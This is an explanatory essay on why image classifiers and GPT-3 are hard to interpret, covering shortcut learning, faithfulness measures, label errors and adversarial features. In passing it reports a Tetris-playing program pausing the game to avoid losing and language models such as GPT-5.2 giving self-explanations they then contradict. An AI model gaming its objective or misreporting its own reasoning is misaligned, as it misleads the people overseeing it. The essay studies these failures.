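# Why image classifiers and large language models are hard to explain

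## What is inside an image classifier and GPT-3, and what it means to call them opaque

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple calculations. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "dog" or "sailboat". A large language model takes a piece of text and returns a likely continuation. GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic these networks carry out, but they often cannot tell why a network labeled a photograph "dog" or chose one word over another. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives examples of people with a stake in the answer, including a bank customer with a low credit limit and a job candidate suing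 for discrimination. Laws and institutions rely on someone being able to reconstruct how a decision was made, which may not be possible with a neural network.

### A linear model and a network of two neurons

Some models pose no such difficulty. Rudner and Toner's example is a linear model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling:

salary = a × age + b × schooling + c

The numbers a, b and c are the model's parameters. A computer adjusts them to fit a set of known salaries and then keeps them fixed. If a is 500, one more year of age adds $500 to the prediction, whoever the person is. Each of the two main parameters therefore states the effect of one input. (Rudner and Toner read a much higher parameter for age as a sign that age matters more. Strictly, that also depends on how widely each input varies, but the parameters still tell a reader what the model does.)

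A neural network computes its output from its inputs through intermediate steps. Each step is a neuron, a unit that computes one number from its own inputs. It multiplies each input by its own parameter, called a weight, adds up the results and another parameter called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum z and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for those inputs.

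Two neurons are enough to break the tie between a parameter and an effect. Suppose neuron A computes max(0, x1 − x2), neuron B computes max(0, x2 − x1), and the network adds the two:

output = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

| x1 | x2 | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Raising x1 from 3 to 4 raises the output when x2 is 1, but raising x1 from 1 to 2 lowers the output when x2 is 3. So x1 has no single effect on the output, even though every weight in the network is 1 or −1. If x1 is the larger input half of the time, the average effect of a small increase in it is zero, and a careless analyst would conclude that x1 does not matter.

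A simple description of this network is that it computes the distance between its two inputs. This describes what the two neurons do together, and nobody could find it by reading either one alone.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528 numbers. The classifier passes them through a sequence of layers. A layer is a group of neurons that take their inputs from the activations of the layer before. In many image networks, a neuron in an early layer receives only a small patch of the picture, and copies of it with the same parameters cover the other patches. According to Rudner and Toner, visualising the layers of one such network shows that early neurons respond to lines, middle ones to textures and more complex patterns, and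 late ones to objects.

The last layer produces one score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 3 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "sailboat" become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

The parameters that produce these scores start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. For each training picture, the computer calculates the loss, a measure of how far the prediction is from the correct answer. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the example, it is 0.17 if the picture shows a dog and 2.17 if it shows a cat. The training program works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, and moves it a small step that way. It repeats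 this over many pictures. Engineers choose the data, the loss and the arrangement of the neurons, but training determines the parameters and therefore the rule the network follows.

### From text to the next token

GPT-3 has the same components, arranged differently in a design called the transformer. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its one task is to score every token that might come next. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), GPT-3 processes up to 2,048 tokens at a time, has 96 layers, and uses a list of 12,288 numbers for each token at each stage.

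The first step, embedding, replaces each token with its own list of numbers. At this point the list doesn't reflect the surrounding text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that it supports only simple guesses, such as "pie" after "apple". The network also adds information about the token's position in the text.

Every layer then computes an output from these lists and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. The final total is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. Each layer has two parts with different functions.

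The attention part consists of attention heads, 96 of them in each layer of GPT-3. A head moves information from one position in the text to another. Following Elhage and colleagues, one can write what a head adds at position i as

h_i = W_O × (sum over positions j of A_ij × W_V × x_j)

Here x_j is the list of numbers at position j. W_V and W_O are tables of parameters that determine what information the head passes on and in what form. The number A_ij is the share that position i takes from position j, and in GPT-3 j can only be the current position or an earlier one. The tables stay fixed after training, but the network recalculates the shares for every text. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with the word "bank". Its embedding fits both a financial institution and a riverside, and heads that bring in information from "water", "mud" and "fish" determine which one the text is about.

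The other part of the layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It contains a row of hidden neurons like those already described, four times as many as there are numbers in the token's list. Each layer of GPT-3 has 49,152 of them. In a language model, "neuron" usually means one of these.

After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into one score per possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token from the likely ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or more such runs, so explaining why GPT-3 gave a certain answer means explaining a long sequence of token choices.

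Training works as it does for pictures, except that the correct answer is the token that actually comes next in an existing text. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the researchers' role to that of a gardener who tends a tomato plant by watering and weeding but does not build it.

### Why "black box" is inexact

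People often call such networks black boxes. Rudner and Toner think the term is "not quite right", because anyone who has the network can look up every parameter, and researchers fully understand the mathematical operations. But researchers don't know how those millions or billions of numbers relate to the concepts people use, such as whatever made a classifier mistake a cat for a dog.

Researchers can record every activation while the network processes a sentence, change some of them and see how the output changes. For comparable access to a brain, a neuroscientist would need a perfect map of it and an electrode on each neuron. Yet Quanta Magazine reports that these numbers do not explain the network's behavior and are little help in predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

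Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes a network's components from its features. A component is a place in the network where computation happens, such as a neuron or an attention head. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "car wheel" or "French text". The network's design provides a complete list of components, but no such list exists for features, so researchers have to propose them and then test whether changing a proposed feature changes the output as expected. Zhao warns against assuming that components and features correspond one to one, since one feature may be spread over many neurons and one neuron may take part in several features.

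### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when a person who can inspect its workings still cannot tell why it gives its outputs. The word is also used more loosely. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning: companies and governments keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical training to read code, and mathematical optimisation over very many variables does not match what Burrell calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Disclosure would deal with the first and teaching with the second. Secrecy is an obstacle for outsiders. For example, Beckmann and Queloz note that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5. But the mismatch would remain even if OpenAI published everything, because it affects the company's own engineers as much as anyone else.

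In the 2020 philosophy article *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and identifies three things a skilled person might still not know about a program.

Someone may not know which algorithm the program carries out, and so lack what Creel calls functional transparency. Large climate models can lack it because programmers have patched them with local fixes that have no basis in theory and may change what the whole model computes. Or someone may know the algorithm but not how the code implements it, and so lack structural transparency. Cosmologists found coding errors in standard software only when they ran the same model in two packages and compared the results. Finally, someone may not know what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope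 on a balloon, and reading the code would not reveal that.

A person can have some of these kinds of knowledge about a neural network without having the others. Given the parameters and a picture, they could in principle trace each neuron's response through the layers to the final label. They would also know the learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusted the parameters during training. But they would not know the learned algorithm, meaning the rule by which the trained network now sorts pictures, or how much each neuron contributed to the result. In Creel's terms, the network lacks functional transparency, and tracing more runs does not by itself provide it.

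### What counts as an explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation of a network may want to know why it gave a particular output or what rule it has learned. Creel insists that answering one question does not answer the other. In the two-neuron network, for example, when x1 is 3 and x2 is 1, the output is 2 because x1 exceeds x2 by 2, and a higher x1 would give a higher output. That explanation is correct for those inputs, but it is not the network's general rule, because it is wrong when x1 is 1 and x2 is 3.

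Much of the early work on image classifiers focused on explaining single outputs. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of a picture that most affected the label. In a picture of a German shepherd, it might mark the muzzle. Rudner and Toner point out that such a map does not help a person understand what would have led to a different label. A rule for how the classifier labels pictures would have to specify this.

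An explanation has to be understandable to a person, faithful to what the network computes, and informative about inputs other than those it was based on. Zhao sets out much the same requirements and argues that meeting only two is not enough. A printout of all of GPT-3's arithmetic would be faithful and would cover every input, but no one could understand it. An account of how a network handles one set of test questions may be readable and correct for those questions but fail on the next set.

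Faithfulness is the hardest of these to define. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an explanation is faithful when it matches the model's internal mechanisms and not only its inputs and outputs. Suppose someone explains the two-neuron network by saying that it squares the difference between the inputs and takes the square root. This explanation predicts every output correctly, but it is unfaithful because the network never squares anything.

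Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, work with a standard that is easier to test: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They applied it to the explanations that language models give of their own answers. A model judged, say, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its judgement. Other language models then had to predict its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

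gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20% of the possible improvement. Over 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ran from 11% to 37%, so the explanations did help with prediction. But between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and killing four women by swerving. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures. The principle was easy to understand, but when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 violated it by swerving.

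Because this test uses only predictions, it could not catch the false story about squares and square roots. Existing measures of faithfulness also sometimes disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses a small artificial model with four inputs. One criterion compares the importance an explanation assigns to each input with the drop in the model's score when that input is missing. The other two depend only on which two inputs the explanation ranks highest. An artificial case cannot show how often such conflicts arise in practice, but because they are possible, calling one explanation "more faithful" than another means little without naming the measure.

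Researchers disagree about why explanations that meet these requirements are so hard to get. Some think image classifiers are hard to explain because they learn cues that nobody intended. Others think models like GPT-3 are too large for a person to follow. A third group blames the way a network stores its concepts, mixed together across the same neurons, because researchers must separate them before they can interpret anything. Some researchers now argue instead that individual neurons can already be interpreted and that earlier tools were poor. Others would give up on explaining the insides of large networks, and would test their behaviour or build simpler models instead.

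## The view that classifiers are hard to explain because they learn unintended cues

Many photographs of cows show pasture, so a network can label most of them correctly by detecting grass. Someone who sees only the correct labels may wrongly explain them by assuming that the network recognises the animal. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcuts" for rules like this, which do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. They argue that shortcuts cause many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks.

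### The case for one cause

Their examples come from very different systems. Image classifiers have missed cows on a beach and labelled green hills with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. BERT, a language model, did better than chance at picking the right line of argument by checking for the word "not". A hiring tool developed at Amazon favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. A program meant to learn Tetris paused the game so that it could not lose. In each case the system found a rule that satisfied the training objective but was not the rule its developers wanted.

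Shortcut learning also explains why classifiers both miss objects and report ones that aren't there. A network that relies on grass to detect grazing animals will miss a cow on sand and report animals where there is only grass. Poor learning alone would explain the misses but not the confident false alarms. Classifiers will also label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty, probably because it contains the curves or parallel lines they learned to detect. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks do generalise, but in unintended directions.

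This is unsurprising because, during training, a change of parameters that makes better use of grass can lower the loss as much as one that makes better use of horns. Which cue the network comes to rely on depends on which cues the pictures contain and which it learns most easily. The arrangement of its neurons, the loss and the training procedure all affect how easily it learns each cue.

### Four sets of rules

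Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by describing four sets of rules, each contained in the one before. Their example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

| Set of rules | What a rule must do to belong | Example that gets no further |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Nothing | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Training solutions | Give the right answers on the training pictures | Memorise each training picture |
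| Solutions on similar data | Also work on new pictures of the same kind | Go by the position of the object |
| Intended solution | Also work when conditions change | (Go by shape) |

Shortcuts are the rules that reach the third set and not the fourth.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network with three layers to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and object, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where stars and moons appear, not their shapes.

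The network could not have learned from the training pictures to use shape instead of position, because both gave the right answer. Counting white pixels also worked, since the moons were smaller. A convolutional network, in which copies of the same neurons cover every patch of the picture, could not have used position as a shortcut, so the outcome depended on the network's design as well as the data.

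The choice of intended rule is, in the paper's words, "in the eye of the beholder". Almost everyone would choose shape in this example, but the choice is less clear in medicine, where a doctor may want a network to use signs that doctors overlook. The definition therefore includes a judgement about purpose. If nobody states the intended rule in advance, people can call any failure under new conditions a shortcut after the fact.

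### Why accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

Suppose 95% of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. One network classifies the animals by background alone, while another uses their shape and correctly classifies 95% of them, whatever the background.

| Network goes by | Similar photographs | Backgrounds assigned at random | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
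| Background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Engineers usually split a collection of images at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then show cows on grass, so the two networks get the same score. A larger test set would only make the 95% figure more precise.

An out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data, can distinguish the networks. But someone has to suspect that the background matters before they think to swap it. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend choosing tests on which current models struggle. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes failure rates on these tests weak evidence of how common shortcuts are in general.

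### Animals in new places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a test of this kind in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. Each camera keeps nearly the same background for months, and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those ten on other days and at nine new locations. With empty frames removed, the classifier got 19% wrong at the familiar locations and 41% wrong at the new ones.

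Beery and colleagues also trained and tested the classifier on pictures cropped to a box around the animal, which removed most of the background. The error rates fell to 8% at locations seen in training and 20% at new ones, so the error still more than doubled at new locations. Lighting and camera angle also vary between locations, and cropping does not remove those differences. The mix of species was similar overall and probably does not account for the gap. The classifier therefore depended on something tied to the locations, but the experiment does not show whether that was the remaining background, the lighting, the camera angle or something else.

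The example of the cow on the beach, which writers on shortcuts often mention, comes from an illustration in the same paper. It shows three photographs labelled by ClarifAI, a commercial service, which found the cow in an Alpine pasture but missed the one on a beach. Three pictures can illustrate the idea but cannot establish how often such failures happen. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the camera-trap pictures, together with pictures from the Serengeti, to test how well wildlife models perform when the region changes.

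### X-rays from new hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) came closer to identifying which cues its networks used. The dataset contained 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2% of X-rays) than at the National Institutes of Health (1.2%) or in the Indiana University network (1.0%).

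The measure was the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. When tested on each system's X-rays separately, it reached only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

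Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. (Geirhos and colleagues mistakenly attribute this ability to the pneumonia classifier itself.) This showed that the X-rays contained information about their hospital. For evidence that pneumonia networks used that information, the researchers ran another experiment. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

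| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC on X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but its score on the Indiana images did not improve. It may have done worse there, but this is less certain because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The result is still stronger evidence than a simple drop in accuracy at a new site, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

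The researchers had less success determining which part of the X-ray identified the hospital. The hospital-detecting network used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. But when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or file compression might explain this. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. The researchers noticed only after looking through the X-rays themselves that the two used scanners from different makers and that the emergency department stored its X-rays with the colours inverted.

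Zech and colleagues also warned that a network trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, may instead learn to detect the chest drain doctors use to treat it. The network would then fail on the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a drain yet. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) examines this problem in a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a general model for medical images. It compares patients with and without drains on a balanced test set, and finds the classifier too confident in one group and not confident enough in the other. The paper explains that the classifier had learned a different base rate for each group, as a well-calibrated model should if the training data differ in that way. On this account, the drain is evidence of pneumothorax in the hospital's archive, and problems arise when doctors use the classifier for another purpose.

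People can see a drain, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points to networks that exploit properties of medical images that are not obvious to people. It also notes that sex, age and race can act as unintended predictors of a diagnosis. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds differences in image resolution and traces left by particular scanners. Researchers have reported unintended cues in other well-known cases, including classifiers for huskies and wolves, for photographs of horses and for COVID X-rays.

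### Texture or shape

The best-known claim about what networks rely on in ordinary photographs is that they favor texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The score is the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

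People identified the object by its shape in 95.9% of these answers. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, did so in 22.1%, and three other CNNs ranged from 17% to 43%. Most of the networks classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time. Its design had not changed, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the original photographs. Another network, which could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, had the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. This suggests that networks learn to rely on texture because small patches are often enough to identify the class without the object's outline.

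Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the mixed pictures also included colour and fragments of shape, and that it filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the picture than the shape did. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

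In their own experiment, they weakened one cue at a time and measured the share of the original accuracy that remained, which the table shows. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid of patches and shuffled them. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, meaning the contours of parts. To reduce texture while keeping most edges, they applied a smoothing filter.

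| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

Reducing texture moderately worsened the basic ResNet-50's performance, while disrupting local shape severely worsened it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

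The two experiments measure different things, and both results could be true of the same network. A network that can recognise a cat by either shape or texture, but follows texture when they disagree, will look strongly biased towards texture in the mixed pictures. Yet smoothing away the texture will reduce its accuracy only a little, because it can still use shape. The two groups also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues in 2018 counted a picture filled with bottles as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Much of what they count as texture may be what Burgert and colleagues call local shape.

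Burgert and colleagues' method also has weaknesses, which they acknowledge. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates artificial edges between the patches, which could confuse a network whatever cues it normally relies on. Both studies still indicate that the basic ResNet-50 depends heavily on small-scale structure and much less than people do on the whole object. ResNet-50 is among the most studied networks in the field, but seven years after the original experiment, researchers still disagreed about how to describe its rule, even with only shape, texture and colour as candidates.

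### Wrong outputs, wrong reasons and wrong reference labels

These studies compare a network's answers with labels that people have supplied, and those labels can be wrong too. The phrase "labelling error" may refer to any of three things:

- The network gives a wrong output, such as "camel" for a cow.
- The network gives the right output for a wrong reason, such as "cow" because of the grass.
- The dataset has a wrong reference label, such as "camel" on a photograph of a cow. A network that answers "cow" then loses a point for being right.

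Wrong reference labels are common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for them in ten datasets. For ImageNet, it compared a network's predictions with the 50,000 labels used for testing and flagged 5,440 as suspicious. Five online workers judged each of these pictures, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. This gave 2,916 errors, or about 6% of the set. The count may be too high because it includes 597 pictures in which most workers saw both the given object and the suggested alternative. It may also be too low because nobody checked the pictures that weren't flagged.

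*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher error rate, based on a check of all 50,000 pictures by trained annotators with help from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those of the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the pictures had more than one valid label. One picture labeled only "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone.

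Bad labels make networks look less accurate than they are. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a classifier with 3 billion parameters made on a carefully checked part of ImageNet. A panel of five reviewers decided that 298 of them, or 44%, should not count, because the network's label was right or defensible or the reference label was faulty. In one case, the network had labelled a car "taxi", although the car had no obvious sign of being one except its yellow colour. The reviewers confirmed the label by recognising a bridge in the background, working out the city and looking up its taxis. It is unknown whether the network used anything besides the colour.

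Of the 378 remaining mistakes, 78% were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog. The reviewers attributed only 13.8% to misleading cues. For example, the network labeled a picture of a desk with a mouse and a monitor "desktop computer", though it showed no computer. Shortcuts may be more common than this figure suggests, because Vasudevan and colleagues studied wrong answers on photographs similar to the training data, and on such photographs a shortcut mostly produces right answers. In the example of cows and camels, the reviewers would never have seen 95% of the photographs on which the network relies on the background, because it labels them correctly.

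Errors in reference labels also affect the tests researchers use to expose shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues recommended ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that several leading networks got wrong. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of its 7,500 labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a similar collection of difficult pictures, and traced 5,464 of them to ImageNet originals with a settled new annotation. It found that 32% of these had no correct label. Such collections are bound to include mislabeled pictures, because a wrong label can make a picture seem difficult. A low score on them is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut until someone has checked the labels against the pictures.

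### The Google Photos case

In 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures and lets people search them by subject, labelled photographs of Black people "gorillas", a deeply offensive error. Google apologised and, according to the Museum of Failure's undated account *Google PHOTOS*, then blocked "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "monkey" and related tags throughout the app.

The block lasted for years. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) describes a New York Times test with 44 pictures, some of which showed primates. The app found cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. The Museum of Failure reports that the block was still there "nearly a decade later". The 2023 test is the latest dated check of the word "gorilla", but Google still restricts searches in the app. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't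 let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the app returned nothing for "cannabis" and related words, in both its AI search and its older one.

No one has publicly established the cause of the original error. The Museum of Failure blames biased and incomplete training data that taught the system to treat skin tone as a sign of species. That rule would be a shortcut, and the explanation is plausible because a network trained on few pictures of dark-skinned people may not learn the difference properly. But the account offers no analysis of the network or its training data. Poor lighting in the photographs, or a system that applied rare labels too readily, could also have contributed. An outsider would need the network, the training pictures and the mislabeled photographs to decide between these explanations. Google could block the word without knowing the cause.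 Blocking it stops the offensive output but leaves in place any rule the network had learned.

### Why an unintended cue is a barrier to explanation

One objection to this view is that shortcuts may explain why classifiers fail, but they can't be what makes classifiers hard to explain. A shortcut is a fault in what a network has learned, and faults can be easy to explain. For example, "it labels an image 'cow' when it detects grass" is shorter and clearer than any description of a cow's shape.

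Part of the reply is that observers assume the classifier has learned the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have very poor colour vision. The rats' rule was simple, but the experimenters already had an explanation that fitted all their results, and they had no reason to drop it until they controlled for smell. People who see a classifier identify cows correctly are in the same position. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result.

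This reply works for grass and paint, which anyone can recognise once they think of them, but some cues have no human name. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found evidence of such cues by studying adversarial examples, which are pictures that a network gets wrong after changes too slight for people to see.

They start from a definition. Take a task with two labels, written y = 1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be a number that measures some property of picture x. The property is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

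average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that an adversary may make to the picture:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

Suppose a property has an average agreement of 0.3, and an invisible change to the pixels can lower it by as much as 0.5, to −0.2. The property is useful on ordinary pictures, but an adversary can use it to mislead the network. Ordinary training doesn't account for this because it rewards a property only for being useful.

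To show that such properties exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each photograph in a collection, they picked another label at random, changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network gave the photograph that label, and stored it under that label. A photograph of a dog might be stored as "cat", for example, though a person would still plainly see a dog. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

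If the tiny adjustments had been meaningless, the new network would have done little better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet it got 87.9%. Because the adjustments might have added faint traces of a cat's visible features, a second experiment exchanged the labels in a fixed way, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible features of these pictures would do badly on ordinary photographs. Accuracy fell to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, still far above guessing, so the network had learned to recognise dogs from patterns that no person could see in the pictures.

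Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on such patterns, nobody can expect explanations of it that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". An explanation that mentions only ears and tails would be easy to follow, but it would leave out the patterns that look like noise, which also helped determine the answer. In their view, solving this requires forcing the network, during training, to use properties that people recognise.

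Later work narrows this claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the invisible patterns are useful to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of a picture. They built one dataset from the invisible patterns and another from the robust properties, and compared training on each with training on the original pictures. On a small version of ImageNet, one label-free method kept 78% of its usual accuracy when trained on the robust properties, but only 7% when trained on the invisible patterns. Li and colleagues conclude that these patterns are a kind of shortcut, useful mainly to networks trained on labels. That makes the patterns less fundamental than Ilyas and colleagues' title suggests, but it doesn't make networks trained on labels, which include most of the classifiers in this debate, any easier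 to explain.

Not every adversarial example involves a hidden pattern of this sort. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes what it calls adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots in one set of parameters and do not depend on any useful property of the data. Fooling a network therefore does not by itself show that the network relies on a cue without a name.

The objection is still partly right. Geirhos and colleagues themselves observe that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why engineers train networks instead of writing rules. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network had 6,963,081 parameters. If it had relied only on signs of disease in the lungs, and not on which hospital an X-ray came from, doctors would have had better reason to trust it. But its method would still have been stored in those parameters, with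 no written rule for doctors to read.

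## The view that models like GPT-3 are too large to follow

Some people think large models are hard to explain because they have too many parameters for anyone to follow. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained had about 7 million parameters, and someone who read one every second without a break would finish in 81 days. GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many, which would take the same reader over 5,500 years. On this view, it hardly matters whether a model relies on sensible cues or accidental ones, because nobody could get through the calculation to find out.

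### Where the 175 billion parameters are

Almost all of GPT-3's parameters are in its 96 layers. The number of parameters in these layers depends on the model's width d, the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. This width is 12,288.

Each attention head uses four tables of parameters: W_V and W_O, which appeared in the formula for a head's output, and W_Q and W_K, which determine the share that each position takes from the others. Over all the heads in a layer, each kind of table contains d × d numbers, so attention needs 4d² parameters. The MLP has 4d hidden neurons, each with d weights coming in and d going out, which makes another 8d². The total for all the layers is

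96 × (4d² + 8d²) = 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion

Most of the remainder is in the embeddings. The MLPs contain two thirds of the 174 billion parameters, divided among about 4.7 million neurons (96 × 49,152). Reading the weights of one neuron would take nearly seven hours.

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models of the same design. The table shows three of them beside the full model, with head and neuron counts calculated from the published dimensions.

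| Model | Parameters | Attention heads | MLP neurons | Reading time at one parameter a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 144 | 37,000 | 4 years |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 576 | 197,000 | 41 years |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 1,600 | 820,000 | 412 years |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 9,216 | 4.7 million | 5,545 years |

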